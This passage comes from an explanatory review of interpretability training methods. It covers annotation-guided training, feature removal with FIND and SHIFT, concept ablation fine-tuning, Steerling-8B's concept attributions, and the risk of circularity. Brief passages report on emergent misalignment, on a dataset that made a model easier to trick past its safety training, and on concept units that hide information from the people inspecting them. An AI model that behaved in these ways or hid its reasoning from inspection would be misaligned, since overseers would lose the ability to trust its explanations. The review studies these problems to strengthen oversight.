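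Tao and Shokri used no maps when they tested their two-stage method on photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, which look almost identical except for the size of their beaks. Each annotation was a small square over the beak. Of the networks trained on photographs with planted coloured squares, theirs were the most accurate on clean photographs. The older gradient penalty rarely beat training without annotations in their experiments. With 60 training photographs, two networks trained with their method gave the same answer 87% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. They tested the method by removing parts of it, but not by moving the annotation squares to random places.

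### Which studies can credit the annotations?

| Study | Did maps move towards the marked regions? | Accuracy on shifted data | Random annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | Yes, slightly | Rose 7 points | Not tested |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Yes, slightly | Rose 8 points | Same gain |
| Ying and colleagues, VisFIS | No, in generated scenes | Rose on all three datasets | Gain disappeared |
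| Viviano and colleagues | With some methods | Rose with some methods, often without better maps | Not in the main comparisons |
| Faruqui and Dubey, 14 abnormalities | Yes, greatly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Faruqui and Dubey, seven diseases | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hong and colleagues | No human regions | Rose in 8 of 12 cases | Brightness masks, on unshifted data only |

Only VisFIS has both a gain on shifted data and evidence from a random control that the annotations helped. The largest improvements in maps come from the X-ray studies, which have neither.

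A useful control for those studies would be to give each X-ray the boxes drawn for another patient with the same abnormality. Unlike random boxes, these would keep the finding's usual size and position. If they raised accuracy on X-rays from a new hospital as much as the patient's own boxes did, the gain would have come from showing the network roughly where hearts and lungs are, and marking each patient's X-ray individually would have added nothing.

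## What happens when people's judgements of internal features guide retraining?

Several groups have gone beyond region masks by having people judge which of a network's internal features suit the task, then retraining the network on those judgements. Most wanted to correct the network by having someone identify features they judged harmful, then remove them or change the training data. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues hoped instead that retraining would make more of the network's decisions explainable.

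Correcting a network can lower coverage. Suppose a classifier relies on ten features and people can name seven of them. If someone removes two named features that are shortcuts, the classifier improves, but coverage falls from 70% to 63% because people can name five of the remaining eight. Removing the three unnamed features instead would raise coverage to 100% but leave both shortcuts in place.

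### Changing the training pictures

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a tool for finding out why an image network fails. It cuts images into patches and displays patches close together if they produce similar activations in the network. A user who notices a pattern names it and picks a few patches that show it and a few that don't. A small added network then learns to use the original network's activations to find more patches that show the pattern, and the user corrects its mistakes over several rounds.

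In one example, a network labelled every pixel of a road scene as road, lost cargo (an unexpected obstacle) or something else. The user saw that the network sometimes missed obstacles under tree shadows, named the concept "shadow", and confirmed that the network did worse on pictures with shadows. Zhao and colleagues then painted artificial shadows across the cargo in the training pictures and trained the network further.

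The score for each class is the area that the network labelled correctly, divided by the area that either the network or the true labels assigned to that class. The score rose from 50.6% to 53.1% for cargo and from 75.8% to 83.6% for road. For a second, stronger network, it rose from 57.4% to 58.6% for cargo and stayed at 82.8% for road.

People used the name "shadow" only to decide which pictures to make, and the network never trained on it. The shadows may not explain the whole gain. They were on the cargo, but the first network improved three times as much on road as on cargo. A comparison with an unrelated change to the pictures would show how much of the gain came from the extra variety.

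Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, searched for concepts again after retraining, so their study is more relevant to coverage. Their concepts came from a program, not from people. The program starts with words that a vision-language model suggests for a class, generates pictures from them, and adjusts the picture generator until the pictures get a high TCAV score. This score uses a direction in one layer that separates activations for the concept pictures from those for random pictures. It is the share of the class's pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the class score.

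For tigers, the concepts "orange black and white" and "orange and black" each scored 0.66 in the image classifier GoogLeNet, and "blurry image", which corresponded to the background, scored 0.62. Taparia and colleagues wanted the network to recognise tigers by the animal alone, so they generated 100 tiger pictures based on the first two concepts and trained the network further on them. Both concepts then scored 1.0, and the search found a new one, "whiskers". Accuracy was 65.6%, which they describe as similar to before.

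They conclude that the network now looks only at the tiger, but TCAV scores can't establish this because they ignore the size of a concept's effect. Suppose that, in a set of 100 pictures, a step towards a concept raises the tiger score by 5 points in 66 and lowers it in the rest. The TCAV score is 0.66. If the step instead raises the tiger score by 0.01 in every picture, the TCAV score is 1.0, although the concept matters far less. Changing the background and checking the network's answers would have been a better test. "Whiskers" may not be new, because another of their searches on GoogLeNet, apparently before the extra training, had already produced striped animals with whiskers.

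The zebra results show a risk of relying on human judgement. One of the three concepts the program found for zebras was labelled "running", but its pictures showed trees. When 19 machine learning engineers chose the concepts they thought relevant, all of them picked stripes and most left out "running". People asked to approve or reject features may be judging what ought to matter rather than what the network uses, which is useful for correcting the network but not for describing it.

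### Switching features off in a text classifier

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) had people judge a network's features. Their text classifiers had 30 features in the layer before the output. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most, and ten crowd workers each chose the class that the phrases suggested. If the majority didn't choose the class that the feature supported, the researchers disconnected the feature. They then retrained only the final layer, on the original data.

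A first experiment tested whether people's judgements were informative. In a classifier of restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features that people rated least relevant slightly improved performance, while disabling the ten they rated most relevant reduced it by a much larger amount. In a classifier of product reviews, disabling the ten lowest-rated features slightly reduced performance, so even those contained some useful information.

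The method reduced gender bias in a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses. Workers' answers led to the removal of about 11 of the 30 features. A measure of how much false positive rates differed between men and women fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the corresponding measure for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

In a classifier of abusive posts, the same procedure removed 12 features and gender bias increased. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced bias on most measures, but lowered the F1 score by 4% and 1% on the two test sets. As with the X-features, a single feature could have several meanings, so someone who can only keep or remove it can't separate the useful part from the harmful part.

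Removing features also helped on new data. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist had learned to treat people's names, such as "Keith", as evidence of atheism. Disabling about 14 features lowered its F1 score from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same source but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious web pages. One would expect this after removing a shortcut that works only in the original data. A comparison with the same number of random features disabled would have made the case stronger.

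Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that the effort of judging features grows with their number, and that BERT-base, a common language model, has 768 before its final layer. One way to limit the work is to show people only the most important features. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) did this for 232 classes of photograph, with five features per class and five crowd workers per judgement. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs (14%) to be spurious. The method relied on heatmaps and generated pictures, so it might miss cues such as gender or race that these can't make visible.

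### Choosing which sparse features to remove

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns to rebuild the original activations from this list. The features are often easier to name than the layer's own units.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used such features in a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels didn't show whether the task was to classify profession or gender.

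They estimated which features the classifier's accuracy depended on and found 67. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and looked at which words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task, including features that promoted female-associated language, and set them to zero. They then trained the edited classifier further on the same biased biographies.

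The test used equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 ordinary units removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
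| 55 sparse features removed, chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 sparse features removed, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Selecting features by people's judgements worked at least as well as selecting them by gender labels, which the annotators didn't have. Retraining then improved accuracy without restoring much reliance on gender, even though gender still predicted every training answer. This is probably because the removed features stayed off, which gave the method the same advantage as the sufficiency loss in the clothing experiments.

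The annotators were the researchers themselves, and they had built the training data so that gender predicted every answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would notice a shortcut they weren't expecting.

In later tests of SHIFT, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model instead of a human to filter the features, and removing them improved biased classifiers built on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. The filter had little influence on which autoencoders did best, since scores before and after filtering had a correlation of 0.81. The language model had judged most of the preselected features interpretable.

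*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) chose features automatically, by their effect on gender predictions, and used autoencoders specialised for the task. Before retraining, its worst-group accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for the original method. After retraining, the figures were 89.5% and 89.0%. These results support removing sparse features and then retraining, but also suggest that a program can do much of the selection.

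### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop a language model from learning a shortcut, whereas SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned one. A person inspects directions in the language model's activations and marks the undesirable ones, and the method removes those directions from the activations while the model trains on new data.

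To remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation pattern h, the method subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

new h = h − (h · v) v

For h = (5, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product h · v is 7. Subtracting 7v, or (4.2, 5.6), from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. Training can't reduce the error by making more use of v, so the model has to fit the new examples some other way.

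One use of concept ablation fine-tuning is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the method reduced this misalignment about tenfold in the two models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. But each model needs its own sparse autoencoder and someone to interpret the features. The same paper proposes stopping training early, which is simpler and requires neither.

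In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt removed a direction associated with a misaligned persona throughout training. They also removed a random direction for comparison, a kind of random control missing from many studies of region masks. In a model where training changed only a small set of added weights, removing the persona direction cut the rate of broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction cut it only to 4.4%. The model kept the narrow coding skill. When all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model could change, removing the persona direction cut the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, and removing a random direction made no difference. The choice of direction clearly mattered, unlike the choice of image regions in the HINT experiments.

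Their results also show that acting on a named feature can backfire. Pushing the activations away from the persona during training, instead of removing the direction, raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while a random push of the same size lowered it.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that could explain this. Suppose the training examples favour a shift of 5 units towards the persona. If steering adds −3 during training, the weights must learn a shift of 8 to compensate, and all 8 remain when the steering stops. If steering adds +3, the weights need to learn only 2. Bhalla and colleagues therefore steer towards a concept to keep a model from learning it, and away from a concept to make it learn more. A person could name a feature correctly and still make the model worse by steering in the direction that seems natural,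 such as away from an unwanted concept.

Their own method asks for human judgement before training starts. It uses sparse features to find concepts that distinguish the preferred responses in a dataset from the rejected ones, then lets the user choose which concepts the model should learn. One way to discourage a concept is to subtract λ times its score from the reward. Suppose a flattering response has a reward of 5 and a flattery score of 4, and a plain one has a reward of 4 and a flattery score of 1. With λ at 0.5, the rewards become 3 and 3.5, so training now favours the plain response.

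Bhalla and colleagues tested four such interventions on Llama-3.1-8B after planting traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the training data. The interventions substantially reduced the traits, though removing individual words or word fragments from the data was less reliable for broad traits. Using the method on ordinary data, they also found that a widely used preference dataset made a model easier to trick into ignoring its safety training.

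Some newer methods leave out the human judgement. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) finds the features to block by comparing a model before and after harmful training, without anyone specifying concepts in advance. This may work better for preventing a known kind of misbehaviour, but it doesn't require anyone to understand the features, so it does little for explanation coverage.

Sparse features also have limits as a basis for human decisions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that adjusting a feature can fail or have unintended effects on particular inputs. It also considers an autoencoder trained on text in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. A single feature might then represent both, and an annotator would again have to keep or remove them together.

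### Did anyone count the names again?

None of these studies compared the share of a network's activations that people could name before and after retraining, though several come close in some respects.

Wang and Zhu trained part of the network on a concept, such as a mammal's head, by requiring it to produce features from which a decoder could redraw the head. To measure how many units in the retrained networks responded to the concept, they erased the head from a picture and recorded how far each unit's activation dropped. They counted a unit as related to heads if its activation dropped by more than the average for its layer.

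The share of such units was higher than in ordinary networks for all four mammal concepts and all three types of network. For rooms, one network type had lower shares than its ordinary version for shelves and seats. But comparing each unit's drop with the average drop across units is a poor way to count them. If five of ten units drop by 2 and the others don't change, the average drop is 1 and the share is 50%. If all ten drop by 5, none drops by more than the average, so the share is 0% even though every unit responds strongly to heads. The measure also covers only concepts chosen before training, so it can't show whether people could name anything else.

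After retraining on concepts, accuracy rose by 4 to 14 percentage points on mammals, but on rooms it rose by 5 points for one network type and fell by 2 and 5 points for the other two. Wang and Zhu also trained a version without the concept loss, and its redrawn heads had about four times the error, which shows that the loss shaped the features. They didn't report that version's accuracy, so the gains on mammals could come from the concepts or from the different network structure.

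Another approach is to change the units that people name, without retraining the language model. Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT with the model's ordinary units but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. With sparse features from an autoencoder, they could judge all 67. However, whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct remains unexplained.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) replaced the human annotator with GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each unit in GPT-2, then used only that explanation to predict the unit's activations on various texts. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 of the 307,200 units had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

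*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how the researchers then reversed the procedure and adjusted what they were explaining to fit the explanation. They started with a random direction in a layer, had GPT-4 explain it, and changed the direction so that its activations better matched the predictions based on that explanation. Then they asked for a new explanation and repeated the process.

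A small example shows why this can work. Suppose an explanation predicts activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 on four texts. One unit's activations are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which have a correlation of 0 with the prediction. Another unit's are 0, 1, −1 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.71. Their sum is 1, 1, 0 and 0, which matches the prediction exactly, so the direction that adds the two units fits the explanation better than either unit alone.

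In layer 10, the directions found this way had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual units. The search left the network unchanged, as retraining only the X-feature module would. The average covers only the directions the search found, so it doesn't show how much of the layer's activity they account for. A closer match to the 2018 proposal would be to hold the explanation fixed and train the network until its units fitted the predictions.

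Two results suggest that a network's training affects how much of it people can name. OpenAI found that training models with different activation functions (the simple function each unit applies to its sum) improved explanation scores. Zhao and colleagues' tool was much better at finding concepts when it used activations from a network trained on a wide range of photographs than from one trained on road scenes. Of the 50 patches the tool was most confident showed dogs, about 90% did when it used the photograph network, compared with about 50% for the road network. For toy cars, the figures were about 70% and 40%. The road network had trained on only three labels, none of which distinguished a dog from any other obstacle. More detailed labels might therefore help a network learn features that people can name, although neither result involved training on names for a network's own activations.

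## How much of a language model's output can be traced to concepts named before training?

Developers can also train a network on detailed labels from the start, before it has any activations to name. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that appears to be the largest network anyone has trained on named concepts. According to the release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), concepts account for over 84% of what determines the model's output. But this figure includes about 100,000 concepts that had no names during training, so the named concepts' share could be far lower.

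### Naming the concepts first

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues proposed naming concepts after training, but Guide Labs did the naming first. Madsen and colleagues describe how an automated system called Atlas named the topics in a large collection of text and marked where they occurred before training began. The names therefore describe text, and how well the training worked determines whether they also describe anything inside the model.

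Atlas started with 6.6 million documents, cut into 44 million short passages. A language model gave each passage about 10 to 15 tags, which produced 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms. Atlas grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, such as "Fire behavior and resistance" or "Careers in sales and support". After merging near-duplicates and adding about 130 labels for things such as tone, Guide Labs had 33,732 concepts.

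A smaller model then used the list to label the training text, about 11 billion passages. A language model rated how relevant the concepts were to their passages out of 5, where 3 means a concept is moderately present. The original Atlas labels averaged 3.50, while the smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 on passages it hadn't trained on. Many of the labels Steerling-8B trained on were therefore probably weak matches.

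### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can write a fluent name for a cluster that has no real theme, so Madsen and colleagues tested the concepts on people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only a list of its most typical words. To find these words, the researchers divided each word's frequency in passages with the concept by its frequency in all passages. If "flammable" makes up 1 in 2,000 words in passages about fire and 1 in 200,000 words overall, it scores 100.

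In each of 303 responses, one of nine annotators named a list of words and rated how coherent it was. The annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27%, and were incoherent or noisy in 17%.

Eight annotators then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human ones 3.50. Names borrowed from related concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them, so the annotators weren't approving just any plausible name.

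The machine had an advantage because it wrote its names from 50 to 100 of a cluster's tags, while people had only the word list. The 34 concepts also make up just 0.1% of the full list. More importantly, the study compares names with text and doesn't involve Steerling-8B, so a name could suit passages about fire perfectly even if the matching part of the model responded to something else.

### Splitting the hidden state

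A language model converts its input into a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Steerling-8B. It then computes a score for every token (a word or word fragment) it could produce by taking a weighted sum of these numbers. Steerling-8B computes its scores the same way, although it is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens within a block of text instead of always writing from left to right.

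Just before that step, a concept module splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Each of the 33,732 known concepts has a direction in the hidden state and an activation between 0 and 1. The module multiplies each direction by its activation and sums the results to get the known part. It computes the discovered part the same way, from 101,196 concepts that the model formed without labels. The residual is what remains of the hidden state after subtracting both parts. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any one token.

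Because the last step is a weighted sum, the token's score splits into the same three parts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the formula for a single concept:

contribution to a token's score = concept's activation × (concept's direction · token's weights)

If a concept has an activation of 0.5 and the dot product in brackets is 4, the concept adds 2 to the token's score. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

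### The training losses

Training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting text. One of them, the concept loss, compares the known concepts' activations with the Atlas labels. Each label applies to a whole passage rather than to individual tokens, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage. If a passage has three tokens and the concept's activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, this probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 1), or 0.6. The loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, if the passage has the label, and −log 0.4, or 0.92, if it doesn't.

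The second case is a weakness, because Atlas treats a missing label as unknown but this formula counts it as a "no".

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply whatever the labelled ones leave out. In a hidden state with only two numbers, (5, 2), the labelled concepts might account for (3, 0), leaving (2, 2) as the target for the discovered concepts. If they supply (2, 1), the squared error is 1, and the missing (0, 1) goes into the residual.

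The independence loss penalises the known and discovered parts for varying together. Without it, a discovered concept could duplicate "Fire behavior and resistance", and the split of credit between the two would be arbitrary. The overlap between the known and discovered parts still rose sharply in the last third of the main training run. Madsen and colleagues revised the loss for a shorter final stage, which reduced the overlap by 19%.

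Dropout keeps the model from depending too heavily on the residual by randomly removing some of it during training, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in the final stage.

These losses don't guarantee that the names fit. Madsen and colleagues measure the fit by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name. With a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the rating depended on how often training replaced the predicted known concepts with the ones in the labels. Replacing them half the time gave a rating of about 3.7. Phasing out the replacement lowered the rating to about 2.6, but the model predicted text just as well, so its prediction performance alone doesn't show whether the names still fit.

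### What the 84% includes

The headline figure comes from this formula, averaged over many predictions:

concept contribution = (|known| + |discovered|) ÷ (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

Each term is the absolute value of one part's total contribution to the predicted token's score. The announcement gives a figure of over 84%. Madsen and colleagues report 85.1% before the final training stage and 87.6% after it.

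Concepts named before training might account for little of the headline figure, which combines known and discovered concepts. In a hypothetical split of 30% from known concepts, 54% from discovered ones and 16% from the residual, the headline figure is 84%, but only 30% comes from concepts named before training. If the known and discovered shares were swapped, named concepts would supply 54% and the headline figure would still be 84%.

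Madsen and colleagues' results combine the known and discovered concepts, so the share due to each is still unknown. One of their trials suggests that the discovered ones matter a good deal. When they compressed the discovered concepts' directions but not the known ones', concept contribution fell from about 90% to about 80%. Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so other researchers could compute the known concepts' share directly.

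Even that share could be misleading, because the formula adds the contributions within each part before taking the absolute value. If some known concepts add 8 points to a score and others subtract 5, the known part counts as only 3, so strong concepts that mostly cancel out would look unimportant.

The discovered concepts can be named after training, as in 2018. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs looks at the tokens each concept promotes most and names the concept if those tokens share a theme, such as British spellings, typing errors or words for "you" in six languages.

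The discovered concepts are somewhat less coherent than the known ones on a score computed from the model's own directions. Known concepts mostly score around 0.35 to 0.45 and discovered ones around 0.20 to 0.30, with a lot of overlap. But a language model rated both groups about equally crisp. These scores weight every concept equally, regardless of how much it contributes to the output, so they don't show how much the later names raise coverage.

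### Do the concepts drive the output?

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. The post calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it.

The linear last step partly answers this question because its formula gives the exact size of each known concept's effect on the output. If a concept contributes 2 points to a token's score, setting its activation to zero and leaving the other parts alone lowers the score by 2.

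Exact contributions are easy to get because the module defines the residual as whatever is left over, so the known, discovered and residual parts add up to the original hidden state even if the concepts are meaningless. Suppose a token's score is 10 and the three parts contribute 3, 5 and 2. A module with random directions might give 7, 9 and −6, which also add up to 10. Ignoring signs, the concepts would then account for 16 out of 22, or 73%, even though the residual cancels part of their contribution.

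Removing the residual is a stronger test. Guide Labs reports that doing so had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the concepts together contain most of the information needed to produce the output. Ismail and colleagues' 2025 design had no residual, so every prediction had to go through concepts. Madsen and colleagues later found that a model trained without a residual performed clearly worse. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a passage, it answered about 31% of questions correctly, compared with 36% for a model with a residual and 25% for guessing.

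Removing the discovered concepts as well would show how well the model performs with named concepts alone. This test would be the closest equivalent to the completeness score that Yeh and colleagues proposed.

Madsen and colleagues separate these issues into five conditions that a model must meet to count as inherently interpretable.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence for Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
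| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the computation that produces the output | The last step uses them directly |
| Agreement | Contributions predict the effect of changing a concept, within a set margin | Exact for changes at the last step |
| Validity | Training covered the kinds of change that the test makes | Training with concepts added to earlier layers came only in the final stage |
| Interpretation | Each description accurately says what its concept encodes | Names match the promoted tokens with an average rating of 3.77 out of 5 |
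| Coverage | Concepts supply at least a minimum share of the prediction | 87.6%, including discovered concepts |

The linear step establishes nativeness and agreement, but it can't establish interpretation. If the concept named "Risk and Danger" also responded to any formal advice, its contribution to the answer about savings would still be exact, but its name would mislead the reader.

The evidence on whether the names fit is mixed. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, where guessing would give 50%, so the activations closely follow the Atlas labels, including any mistakes in them. The average rating of 3.77 is less impressive, since a 3 means many of the promoted tokens are off-topic and a 4 means most of them fit.

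The exact contributions also cover only the last step. They can show that "Risk and Danger" raised a token's score, but not why the earlier layers activated that concept for this question. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't make the whole model understandable.

Adding a concept's direction to the earlier layers tests whether the rest of the model responds to it. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 concepts near the end of the main training run. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Adding the direction scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. Roughly a third of less common concepts never became active at any strength the researchers tried.

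They then trained the model to activate an added concept and to produce words associated with it. The finished model scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. This training makes the concepts more useful as controls. But it rewarded the model for responding to added concepts, so the improvement is weak evidence of what the concepts do when nobody adds them.

### The cost of the concept module

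Madsen and colleagues tested whether making models interpretable harms performance more as they get larger. They trained diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models of many sizes, with and without the module. For a given amount of computing, the models with the module were slightly worse at predicting text, and the gap didn't grow with scale. One likely reason is that the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the model grows. The module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only about 4% of Steerling-8B's.

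Concept contribution rose with scale, and the names fit better, but Steerling-8B fell slightly short of the forecasts made from smaller models. Its concept contribution was 87.6%, against a forecast of 91.9%, and its names had an average rating of 3.77, against a forecast of 3.87. The rise in contribution doesn't necessarily mean that the named concepts account for more of the output. A larger model represents more things, and if the list of names stays fixed, the discovered concepts could supply all of the increase.

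Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, two older models of similar size trained with about twice as much computation, averaged 48.2% and 49.3%. Steerling-8B's lead comes from the two mathematics tests. On the other five, it averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.0% and 64.3% for the older models. Four other open models, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B, averaged between 60.0% and 67.3% on all seven. All of these models were trained on different data, so the paired models are a better guide to how much the concepts lower performance.

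### Units that are easier to name without any names in training

A network can also become easier to explain without any labels. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 units in each main processing layer be active for any token. This limit forces each unit to specialise.

They tested 100 random units much as OpenAI had tested those of GPT-2. GPT-4o-mini described each unit, then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the unit and ten that didn't. Guessing would sort about half the passages correctly.

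| Model | Passages sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Sparse, 8,192 units per layer | 86.6% |
| Ordinary, equally good at predicting text | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, 8,192 units per layer | 66.7% |

The sparse model scores 43% higher than the ordinary model that predicts equally well. The ordinary model with as many units as the sparse one gained much less, so most of the improvement comes from limiting how many units can be active. Allowing fewer active units makes predictions worse, but a wider layer can compensate. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that going from 64 active units to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide.

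The objection to Steerling-8B does not apply to this result, because the descriptions played no part in training. If a description predicts when a unit is active, we have learned something about the network.

The sparse model's predictions also depend on few units. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 98%. When the researchers switched off all but 11 units, the model kept 95% of that probability. A small set of units, with a median of 12 units, met the same standard for 14 of 15 further prompts. This kind of explanation follows the computation through all the layers, whereas Steerling-8B's contributions describe only the last step.

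However, the 86.6% does not measure coverage, and the test makes descriptions look more precise than they are. Half of the test's passages activate the unit, but in ordinary text an average unit is active for only about 0.1% of tokens. If a description were right 87% of the time for both active and inactive tokens, in 100,000 tokens it would correctly pick out 87 of the 100 that activate the unit, along with about 13,000 that don't. The model is also tiny, with five layers, and Korznikov and colleagues note that its units mostly capture simple wording and story conventions. Units in a larger model would have to represent more abstract ideas, which may be harder to describe.

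## When does higher coverage merely repeat what was trained in, and how can a study tell?

Korznikov and colleagues described the units of their sparse model only after training, so each description could have turned out wrong. A name is much weaker evidence once a network has trained on it. If training rewards a unit for responding wherever an annotator typed "wing", a good match between the unit and the name mainly shows that the training worked. An explanation is circular when it agrees with human names because the network was trained on them, since that agreement is no evidence about how the network decides.

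### What a match can still show

Finding that names fit can be weaker evidence of what a network relies on if the network was trained on those names. Suppose we think a bird classifier is equally likely to rely on parts of the bird or on something else. Suppose also that, without training on names, there is an 80% chance that most of the names people try will fit if it relies on bird parts, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Finding that most of them fit then raises the probability that it relies on bird parts from 50% to 80%. If training on the names makes the chance of a fit 95% in both cases, the same finding leaves that probability at 50%.

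This argument limits what we can infer from a match, but it doesn't show that the explanations are wrong. Imagine two retrained classifiers whose "wing" units both match people's names in 95% of new photographs. In the first, the species scores depend heavily on the unit, and switching it off changes many answers. In the second, the later layers use the background instead of the unit. The match shows that both networks can detect wings, but "wing" correctly explains only the first network's decisions. It does so even though the name came from training, so retraining a network to rely on named concepts does make it easier to explain.

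A unit can also affect the answer in ways that its name doesn't cover. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a unit called "sports" that also encodes gender. Even if the unit's effect on the output is measured correctly, someone who reads "sports" won't know that gender contributed to it. The charge of circularity therefore holds when the names fit but the later layers either ignore the named units or use something else in them.

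### Scoring with the yardstick used in training

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Dembinsky and colleagues apply it to explanation-guided training, where agreement with region masks is a proxy for a change in the evidence the network uses. Training directly for agreement can increase it without changing that evidence, as seemed to happen in their clothing experiments.

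A naming project measures coverage using the method that draws the activation maps and the people who name them, and training could make either less reliable. If one annotator calls any bright spot near the head "eye", retraining on that annotator's names could produce more such spots, which the same annotator would again call "eye". If coverage rose from 70% to 88% for the original annotators but only from 70% to 73% for new ones, 15 of the 18 points would reflect the original annotators' habits.

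Dembinsky and colleagues suggest training networks towards deliberately uninformative or implausible annotations to test how far the appearance of an explanation can diverge from the network's behaviour. If a bird classifier's maps moved to the sky while its answers still depended on the bird, this would show that such training can change the maps without changing the evidence the classifier uses. Researchers could run the same test with names by training units to match obviously wrong ones and checking whether the network's answers changed.

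### Names that carry hidden information

A unit can match its name perfectly and still leak other information. For example, a network might score each picture from 0 to 1 for "wing" and report a wing whenever the score is above 0.5. It gives albatrosses 0.91, mallards 0.93 and terns 0.95. Every picture shows a wing, so all the reports are correct. But the next layer can distinguish the species by the second decimal, and the explanation "wing" leaves this out.

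Training can favour such a code because it adds little to the concept loss. With the usual concept loss of −log of the score, the three scores have an average loss of about 0.07, compared with 0.01 if the network gave every wing 0.99. If the network would otherwise have to guess between the three species, the code can reduce the species loss by up to log 3, or 1.10. Training both halves of the network together therefore favours the code unless the concept loss has a very large weight.

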